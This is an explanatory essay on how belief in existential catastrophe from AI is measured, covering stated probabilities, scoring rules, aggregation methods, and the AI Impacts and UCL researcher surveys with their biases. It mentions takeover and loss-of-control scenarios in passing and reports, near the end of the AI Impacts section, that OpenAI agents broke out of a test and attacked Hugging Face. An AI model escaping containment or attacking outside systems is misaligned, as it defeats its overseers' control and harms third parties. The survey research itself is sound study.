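# Measuring belief in existential catastrophe from AI and other risks

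## What is being measured, and how a belief about extinction becomes a number

For about half a century, researchers have tried to measure how likely people think it is that a disaster will wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. They usually study AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Most ask people directly, through surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments. Others infer beliefs from bets, savings and asset prices. The estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. Some of that range comes from differences in the questions people answer and in how researchers summarize the answers, rather than from differences in belief.

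Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that he personally puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity "within the next decade" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The same day, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as NDTV Profit reported in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). If he is right, it is fair to ask what the 10% measures.

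### A number for a degree of belief

One view is that a person's stated probability of existential catastrophe from AI, informally called p(doom), measures nothing. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the newsletter writer Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Hinton's figure that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

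They are right that the figure isn't based on a record of past cases. We can estimate the odds of dying in a plane crash from a century of flights, but we have no set of earlier civilisations in which to count extinctions by AI. But probability can also mean the strength of one person's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is called subjective probability, and it doesn't require a record of past cases. To find Hubinger's, we could offer him a choice of two tickets to the same prize. One pays if AI kills everyone within ten years, assuming for the sake of the exercise that someone survives to award the prize. The other pays if a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red, is red. If he prefers the first ticket, his probability is above 10%. We would then add red balls until he had no preference, and the share of red balls at that point would be his subjective probability.

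The method requires a person's probabilities to be consistent, so he can't give extinction by 2050 a higher chance than extinction by 2100. Shendruk's main complaint is that a number can pass this test and still have little basis. But a poorly founded belief is still a belief, and people often vote and invest based on such beliefs.

### Why nobody can score the forecast

For ordinary events researchers have a good way to make people report what they really believe, which is to pay them by a scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. A forecaster reports a probability f. Once the matter has settled itself, let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is (f − o)², and lower is better. A forecaster whose true belief is p therefore expects a score of

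p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when f = p, so people get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 10% and reports it expects a score of 0.09. Reporting 0% or 20% instead raises the expected score to 0.10, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25.

If the event is extinction, nobody will be left after it happens to calculate the score or be affected by it, so the term p(1 − f)² drops out of the forecaster's expected penalty. The remaining term, (1 − p)f², is smallest at f = 0, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting zero, whatever they believe.

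A prize paid in 2100 also gives forecasters little reason to be accurate, because many of them will be dead by then. Survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence for a 1% forecast of extinction over a 10% one, since it is only 1.1 times as likely under the first as under the second (0.99 against 0.90). Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors can still be scored, but the long wait and the weak evidence remain problems. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided the wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

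No scoring rule applies to a public statement, so a speaker can use it for something other than reporting a belief. In October 2026, Hinton said that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview in the Guardian. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes 10% as possible shorthand, inside a laboratory, for enormous uncertainty. If "10%" means roughly "too much to ignore", a person might say 20% tomorrow without having changed their mind.

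### Outcome, cause, deadline and condition

Hinton's estimates bear this out, since his figure has barely changed while the outcome it refers to has changed several times. In December 2024 he gave 10–20% for human extinction within thirty years, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), a Hungarian summary of another Guardian report. In an interview covered by Fortune, he gave 10–20% for AI taking control, with no date, and called the figure a "wild guess". In September 2026 he gave the BBC a figure of 10% for the death of all humans within a decade. He later told the broadcaster NDTV that the chance of catastrophic harm was 10–20%, and called this more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

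The choice of outcome matters most. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of all but a few thousand where a study sets such a threshold. The 2022 tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Disempowerment leaves people alive but with a permanent and severe loss of control over their future. Existential catastrophe includes both, along with any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Hadshar sets beside the tournament's, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The institute defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

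Only some of these outcomes nest within one another. A person's probability of existential catastrophe can't be lower than their probability of extinction, since every extinction is an existential catastrophe. But a plague that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild is a global catastrophe and not an existential one, while a bloodless takeover by machines is an existential catastrophe and not a global one. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", he did not name any of these outcomes, so his figure can't meaningfully be subtracted from Hubinger's.

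The cause can be defined as loosely as the outcome. Axios lists under "doom" both a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help and an AI system that escapes its makers. A respondent who counts the terrorist will give a higher number than one with the same beliefs who doesn't. In a survey that covers several risks, respondents may also count the same deaths under both AI and pandemics.

Even careful readers lose track of deadlines. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which leaves less than half the time for the same probability. Hinton has changed his own deadline deliberately. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

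Some probabilities of catastrophe depend on a condition that readers can easily miss. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment. He gave no probability for that condition. Suppose a person thinks catastrophe is 40% likely if some condition holds and negligible otherwise, and gives the condition an even chance. Their overall probability is 0.5 × 40%, or 20%, and both 40% and 20% accurately report the same belief. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) presents Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range of 10–25% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim". But Amodei's range is for a civilizational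 catastrophe, which some people might survive, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty holds if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The four do disagree, but we can't tell by how much from these numbers alone.

### From a total to a yearly risk

Differences of deadline, at least, yield to arithmetic. Let h be the annual hazard, the chance of catastrophe in one year given that it has not happened before. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through T years is e^(−hT). Set this equal to 1 − P, where P is the total probability over the period, and solve:

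h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

A 10% risk over ten years works out to −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05% a year. Hinton's 10–20% over thirty years works out to 0.35–0.74% a year. The same headline figure of 10% therefore implies three times the yearly risk if it covers ten years instead of thirty.

The formula can also convert an annual hazard into a total. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which accumulates to 9.5% over a century. That total is close to Hubinger's floor, but the annual hazard is about a tenth of the one implied by Hubinger's floor.

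The weak point of the conversion is that it assumes a constant hazard, which hardly anyone who worries about AI believes in. Hubinger regards the risk from present models as low, Financial Express reported, but fears the superintelligence that might come from systems improving themselves, so his hazard presumably starts near zero and climbs. The 1.05% is an average over his decade, and extending it to 2100 would imply a total risk of about 54%, which he never stated. The conversion is still useful because saving and lending respond to risk per year (economists treat the hazard as an addition to the interest rate), and without it surveys can't be compared with markets.

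### Boiling many answers down to one

Whoever reports a survey must also choose how to combine the answers, and readers seldom see that choice. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is about 15%, which is higher than four of the five answers. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converts the result back into a probability. That gives about 3.7%.

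| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 5% | 15.2% | 3.7% |
| The same, without the 60% | 3% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| The same five, with 0.001% in place of 0.1% | 5% | 15.2% | 1.5% |

A single alarmed respondent can account for most of the mean. The geometric mean of odds has the opposite problem, because it treats a drop from 0.1% to 0.001% as large, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the group's result zero. It suits a group whose members err by factors of ten, while the mean suits someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. A few extreme answers barely move the median, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are. Answers about extinction commonly span several orders of magnitude, so the choice among these methods can change the headline figure more than a real change of opinion would.

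### The first polls

The earliest attempt used words instead of numbers. In 1973, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, some of whom answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Nobody now knows what percentage the respondents meant by "substantial".

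In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire, guessing the percentage chance of different disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median guesses.

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
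| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

The same people estimated the probability of three death tolls, so the table shows how much their answers depend on the outcome they were asked about. For nuclear war, the median falls from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction. For AI, the median is the same for both, which suggests that these respondents thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

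The 19% figure for extinction from any cause became famous. Spread over the 92 years to 2100, it is about 0.23% a year, roughly a fifth of the yearly risk that Hubinger's floor implies for AI alone. It is also weak evidence. Respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and the report does not include a count of them. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though they note that some may have meant zero, and omitting a zero can raise a median but never lower it. They told readers to take the results with a grain of salt.

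The next poll covered only AI and was better documented. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people replied. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run", from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they assigned 18% to existential catastrophe.

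That 18% has no deadline and is conditional on the machines existing, so it isn't directly comparable to the 5% for AI from 2008. Someone who answered 18% and gave such machines an even chance of ever existing would put the overall probability at 9%. The 18% is also a mean. The paper gives medians for its other estimates but not for this one, so readers can't tell whether a few very high answers pulled it up.

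The result also depended on who replied. Participants at two Oxford events on artificial general intelligence gave existential catastrophe a 24% probability, and participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave it 18%. The hundred most cited AI authors gave it 8%, and members of the Greek AI association gave it 6%. The response rates for these groups were 65%, 49%, 29% and 10% respectively, so the more worried groups were also more likely to reply. The two most worried groups had attended conferences that the pollsters themselves organised or hosted. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, lowers the overall estimate from 18% to about 12%. This assumes that the people in each group who didn't reply think like those who did, which nobody checked.

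### Stated beliefs and proxies

All of these figures come from elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to state a belief as a probability. What people state depends on who is listening. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, claimed that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and voice fear in private. A few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, Axios reported that others saw the post itself as fear marketing. Publicly stated probabilities would be too low if Coxon is right, and too high if people are exaggerating their fear as marketing.

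Researchers can also infer the belief from a proxy, meaning behaviour or a price, instead of asking people for it. Somebody who expects a 1.05% annual chance that everyone dies has a little less reason to save for old age, and lenders who share the expectation should want slightly more interest. People have a reason to be careful in these decisions because they can lose money by getting them wrong. But people also save little because they are poor, or because they expect to be rich, so a researcher who wants to infer a belief about extinction from savings first needs a model of everything else that affects saving.

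## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

The early polls relied heavily on people who had chosen to attend conferences about advanced AI or global catastrophes, so they were a poor guide to what ordinary AI researchers believed. To reach a more representative group, Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, looks up everyone who has recently published at the leading machine-learning venues and writes to them individually. The team has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but the results of the last round did not come out until September 2026.

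The median answer to the survey's main question about human extinction, or something comparably bad, was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% in the latest round. Despite this increase, researchers probably didn't become twice as worried in fourteen months.

### Who gets the email

For the first two rounds, the team invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. In 2022 it invited a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 answered. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

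For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered. Before the main mailing, the researchers ran a trial on a tenth of the addresses, offering $50 to half the people and nothing to the rest. Those offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They also registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

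The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, as Grace explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics that she published in October 2025. This was meant to avoid attracting people who worry about AI or putting off people who don't.

For the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. They got 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 to analyse.

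In 2023, most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which kept the survey to about 15 minutes. Random assignment also makes it possible to test the effect of wording, because a difference between groups shown different wordings must come from the wording if it is too large to be sampling error. The questions have barely changed between rounds, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes, so the same comparisons are possible in each round.

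### The questions and the 2023 answers

Every respondent gets two questions about catastrophe. In one, they assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. Müller and Bostrom used the same phrase in their poll, but Grace's team uses a much more demanding definition: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2,704 answers from 2023 appear in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

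| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 10% | 23% |

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of all respondents, 38% gave it at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

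The other question comes near the end and is more direct. Respondents give a probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent sees one of three versions. Half get a basic version, in which the cause is "future AI advances". A quarter get a loss-of-control version, in which the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter get a version the team introduced in 2023, which adds "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording.

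| Version | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Loss of control | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Basic, within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10%. Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that individual answers to the basic version ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, but their answers can't confirm the researchers' figures because the models were probably trained on published polls like this one.

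None of the three versions covers extinction alone. News reports tend to shorten the result to "a 5% chance of extinction", but respondents were estimating the probability of something much closer to existential catastrophe. Grace concedes that this shorthand can mislead. She doesn't know how respondents split their 5% between everyone dying and everyone losing control, and some of their written comments suggest that extinction was the smaller part.

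Only the hundred-year version has a deadline, so only its answers can be converted into an annual risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, a 5% chance works out to about 0.05% a year, and the mean of 14.4% to about 0.16%. The higher figure is about a seventh of the yearly risk that Hubinger's floor implies.

### What a change of wording does

If AI destroys humanity because humans can't control it, then AI advances have destroyed humanity. The loss-of-control version therefore describes a subset of what the basic version describes, and its probability can't be higher. Yet in 2023 respondents gave it a mean probability of 19.4%, against 16.2% for the basic version, and a median twice as high. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which version, and the 2022 survey showed a gap in the same direction. Naming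 a mechanism seems to make the outcome easier to picture, and people then judge it more likely, a mistake psychologists have known about for decades. Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair if the aim is to tell 5% from 0.05%, but not if it is to tell 5% from 10%.

Adding the deadline "within the next 100 years" had a much smaller effect, leaving the median at 5% and lowering the mean by less than two percentage points. Perhaps respondents think that nearly all the danger falls in this century. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* considered it "far-fetched" that much of it lies further off. Or perhaps respondents paid little attention to the deadline. Asking the question with a ten-year deadline would help distinguish these explanations, since anyone paying attention should then give a noticeably lower number.

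The largest discrepancy is between the two kinds of question. The mean answer was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment in the basic version. The first figure should be higher, since that question assumes that machines better than humans at everything will exist, and most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity require something like them. The same commenter suggested that some people may think severe disempowerment would be good, which might explain the discrepancy, though the commenter later said they had misread which questions the post was comparing. A researcher who hopes that wise machines will take over and look after us could give 30% to disempowerment and almost nothing to "extremely bad". The answer format may matter too. In the five-outcome question, respondents can raise the probability of catastrophe only by lowering that of another outcome,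 while the direct question doesn't require this adjustment. Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a sign that most of the "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or disempowerment, but the means suggest that many respondents treated the two questions as different.

These effects are small compared with those in the team's questions about dates. The team asks some respondents when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning machines that beat human workers at every *task*. It asks others about "full automation of labor", meaning machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

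| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody knows why the gap is so big. Before the occupations question, respondents estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job they expect to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may lead them to give a later final answer. Only the tasks question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also picture employers replacing their staff, even though they are told to consider only what is feasible.

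The forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents name the year by which they think a development has a 50% chance of having happened, and half give the probability that it will happen within a fixed number of years, such as ten or twenty. In 2023 the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among those who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities.

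The extinction figures look almost suspiciously steady, given that forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same thing can differ by 56 years. I suspect the figures are steady because the three direct versions of the question barely differ.

All of them use the same twelve words about extinction and disempowerment. The five-outcome question describes the outcome differently, and its mean answer is a little over half as large.

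### The objections, and Grace's replies

Nonresponse may have biased the results. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk. Those researchers may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that 15% is a normal response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, and suggested that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. That only shows that other surveys have the same problem. Her better evidence is that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If researchers were declining the survey because they dislike questions about extinction, some of those who met such questions without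 expecting them should have quit.

Her team also looked up the people who didn't reply. Women, who were only about a tenth of those invited, took part at 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and their median on the direct question was 10%, against 5% for North Americans and Europeans. Correcting for their lower participation would therefore raise the result.

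Her strongest argument draws on a survey question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median on the direct question was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they were alarmed about AI.

That rules out the explanation that AI-safety enthusiasts were heavily overrepresented in the sample. A group that did select itself for interest in the subject gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard was in the 40–60% range before the event, on an adapted version of the question. The changed wording and answer format may explain part of the difference.

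A milder bias is harder to rule out, and it could be enough to overturn the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster. In 2023, about 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to the "extremely bad" outcome. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. The claim that a sizeable minority sees at least a 10% chance is much more secure. Even if nonrespondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more, about 22% of everyone invited would still do so. The bias could also run the other way. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

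Other critics suspect bias from the sponsor, because Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on AI risk, funded the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has links to the AI-safety community. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes on the $50 payments, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if she wanted to introduce it. In 2022 she also tried invitations under different logos, including one from a well-known AI-safety institute, and some with no logo, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. This answers the charge of rigging well, but doesn't address the possibility that people who worry about extinction are more inclined to ask about it. The better safeguard is that anyone can read the questions, and that Grace's own papers report the framing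 effects that count against her headline result.

The wording may also lead respondents. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" gives an example that some of them would never have thought of. Grace points out that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and that several wordings gave similar medians. But everyone has seen the example by the time they reach the direct question at the end, and the similar medians are weak evidence against a leading effect because every wording mentions extinction. The survey can show how likely researchers think extinction is once someone has raised it, but not whether they were already thinking about it.

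Another suspicion is that people who answer 5% haven't thought about the question and mean something far smaller. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. She adds that if 5% were a confused way of writing "practically never", the many answers of 10% and 50% would need the same explanation. She notes that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave slightly higher numbers, with a median of 9%.

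She is convincing about the tiny probabilities, but the other evidence supports her less well. People who think a lot about AI risk may do so because it already worries them, as her own paper admits, so their 9% doesn't show that reflection raises the number. (A table in that paper suggests a far bigger effect, with 71% of the more thoughtful group giving over 10% to extremely bad outcomes. But the overall figure is 38%, which would mean that almost nobody in the moderately thoughtful group did so. The 71% was probably swapped with the 41% listed for extremely good outcomes.) The 5% from people who had hardly considered the matter helped her answer the charge of biased participation, but here it helps her critics. For some of these people, the subject had only "come up in conversation a few times". If they give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what a numerate person says when asked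 about something alarming and unfamiliar.

Grace thinks the numbers are worth having because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that some do. She doesn't defend the estimates as reliable forecasts, but the survey would show this even if all of them were badly wrong.

The remaining objection has become more serious with time. The companies building the most advanced systems publish less and less at the six venues, so their researchers are probably under-represented, as the team acknowledged when it released the latest round. Grace didn't discuss this in 2025, though she noted that respondents in industry and in universities had similar medians in 2023. But "industry" includes many firms that are nowhere near the frontier. It is also unclear whether including the missing researchers would raise or lower the result. Geoffrey Irving,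 who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech report. But both gave their estimates in a series of filmed interviews whose makers recruited through their own contacts and ended up with a disproportionate number of safety researchers. Colleagues who think the danger is negligible had less reason to take part.

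### Did researchers become more worried?

Portfolio reported that the median on the basic version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median moved so much more than the mean because people like round numbers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for the latest round as 1%, 10% and 25%. When most people choose from a few round values such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median stays at 5% until enough of them give higher answers, and then it jumps to 10%.

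In 2023, the share of respondents giving at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three versions of the question. The 51% must come from the loss-of-control version, because its median was 10%. The other two had medians of 5%, so fewer than half of their respondents gave 10% or more. Weighting the versions by their number of answers puts the overall share for 2023 between 44% and 48%. In 2024 it was 51%. If the mix of versions was about the same in both years, an increase of three to seven respondents in every hundred giving at least 10% was enough to double the median.

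Even that shift may not be a change of belief, because the team surveyed different people each time. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, the list of authors was a year newer, and removing the people invited by mistake cut the sample by almost a quarter. The overall mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%, which a slight change in who replied could produce. The rise is only about twice its standard error if the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023.

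Relying on one question to judge whether researchers have become less worried can be misleading. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean on the basic version of the direct question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The other answers from 2024 don't suggest growing alarm among researchers either. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 34% of respondents chose one slower than the current pace, compared with 35% the year before. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose from 70% to 72%, while the share who saw AI-generated false information as a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%. However, the share who preferred a "much slower" pace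 rose from 5% to 9%. That would fit a small group of already worried researchers becoming more worried while most of their colleagues' views stayed the same.

To find out, Grace's team would have to ask the same people the same question twice. Any new round would also bring the results up to date, because the latest answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published. The researchers answered before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and before the head of Anthropic called for slower development that September.

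## How the result changes with who is asked and whether a number is requested

In the summer of 2024, between the last two rounds of Grace's survey, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question mentioned neither extinction nor probability, and only about 3% of the answers named existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in the media and in policy. The same researchers could have given both these answers and the ones behind Grace's medians of 5% and 10%, although the two results seem to conflict.

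### The worst worry and the probability

The UCL team took its sample from an online repository where researchers post papers before peer review. The team found about 165,000 people who had put a paper in one of four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them without offering payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. About 5,300 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those, or roughly 4% of those it emailed. The sample is broader than Grace's because it includes scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

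Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote something about their worst worry. Topic-sorting software proved unhelpful, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and after discussion the team settled on 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

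| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people, and it depends on how the coders defined their categories. Adding "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" would raise it to at most 8.4%, and adding the vaguer worries about advanced AI and safety would raise it to at most 12%. The true totals are lower if some answers were put in two of these categories. Not everyone in those categories was thinking of the end of humanity, though someone who feared an engineered plague may have been counted under "malicious use" instead. On any reasonable count, most researchers worry more about something else.

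We can infer very little about the probability researchers would give from how many name extinction as their main worry. Suppose 100 researchers all put existential catastrophe from AI at 5%, and all are sure that AI will flood elections with false information. If they worry most about what they are sure of, none of them names extinction, even though the median probability is 5%. Now suppose three researchers say 90% and the other 97 say 0.01%. Three name extinction, much as in the UCL survey, but the median is 0.01%.

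The UCL result does raise the question of whether researchers believe the 5%, though. A 5% chance that all eight billion people die is 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Researchers who believed the number and ranked their worries by expected harm would nearly all name extinction. Researchers may still mean the 5%, since people tend to worry about what is near and familiar. But the result fits the suspicion that many of them say 5% when asked for a number and otherwise seldom think about the subject.

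O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that asking Grace's questions treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the results hide how uncertain and divided the field is. Their criticism is fair if anyone reads the 5% as a reliable forecast. Their complaint about division is weaker, because the individual answers vary enormously and only the median hides this. The open question also loses information, because it records only each person's top concern and so can't distinguish a researcher whose second-worst fear is extinction from one who thinks the idea absurd.

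### A researcher survey from October 2026

A smaller survey came closer to putting both questions to the same people. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced models. The figures match a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. In that survey, 39.2% wanted slower development and 15.7% a temporary suspension, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account. The total is 54.9%, but the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even a perfectly random sample of this size wouldn't establish that most researchers agree.

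Cybernews apparently asked respondents for a probability. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report. Playtech's longer account doesn't mention the question, and Alliancy gives neither a median nor a definition of catastrophe, so the figure isn't a good check on Grace's.

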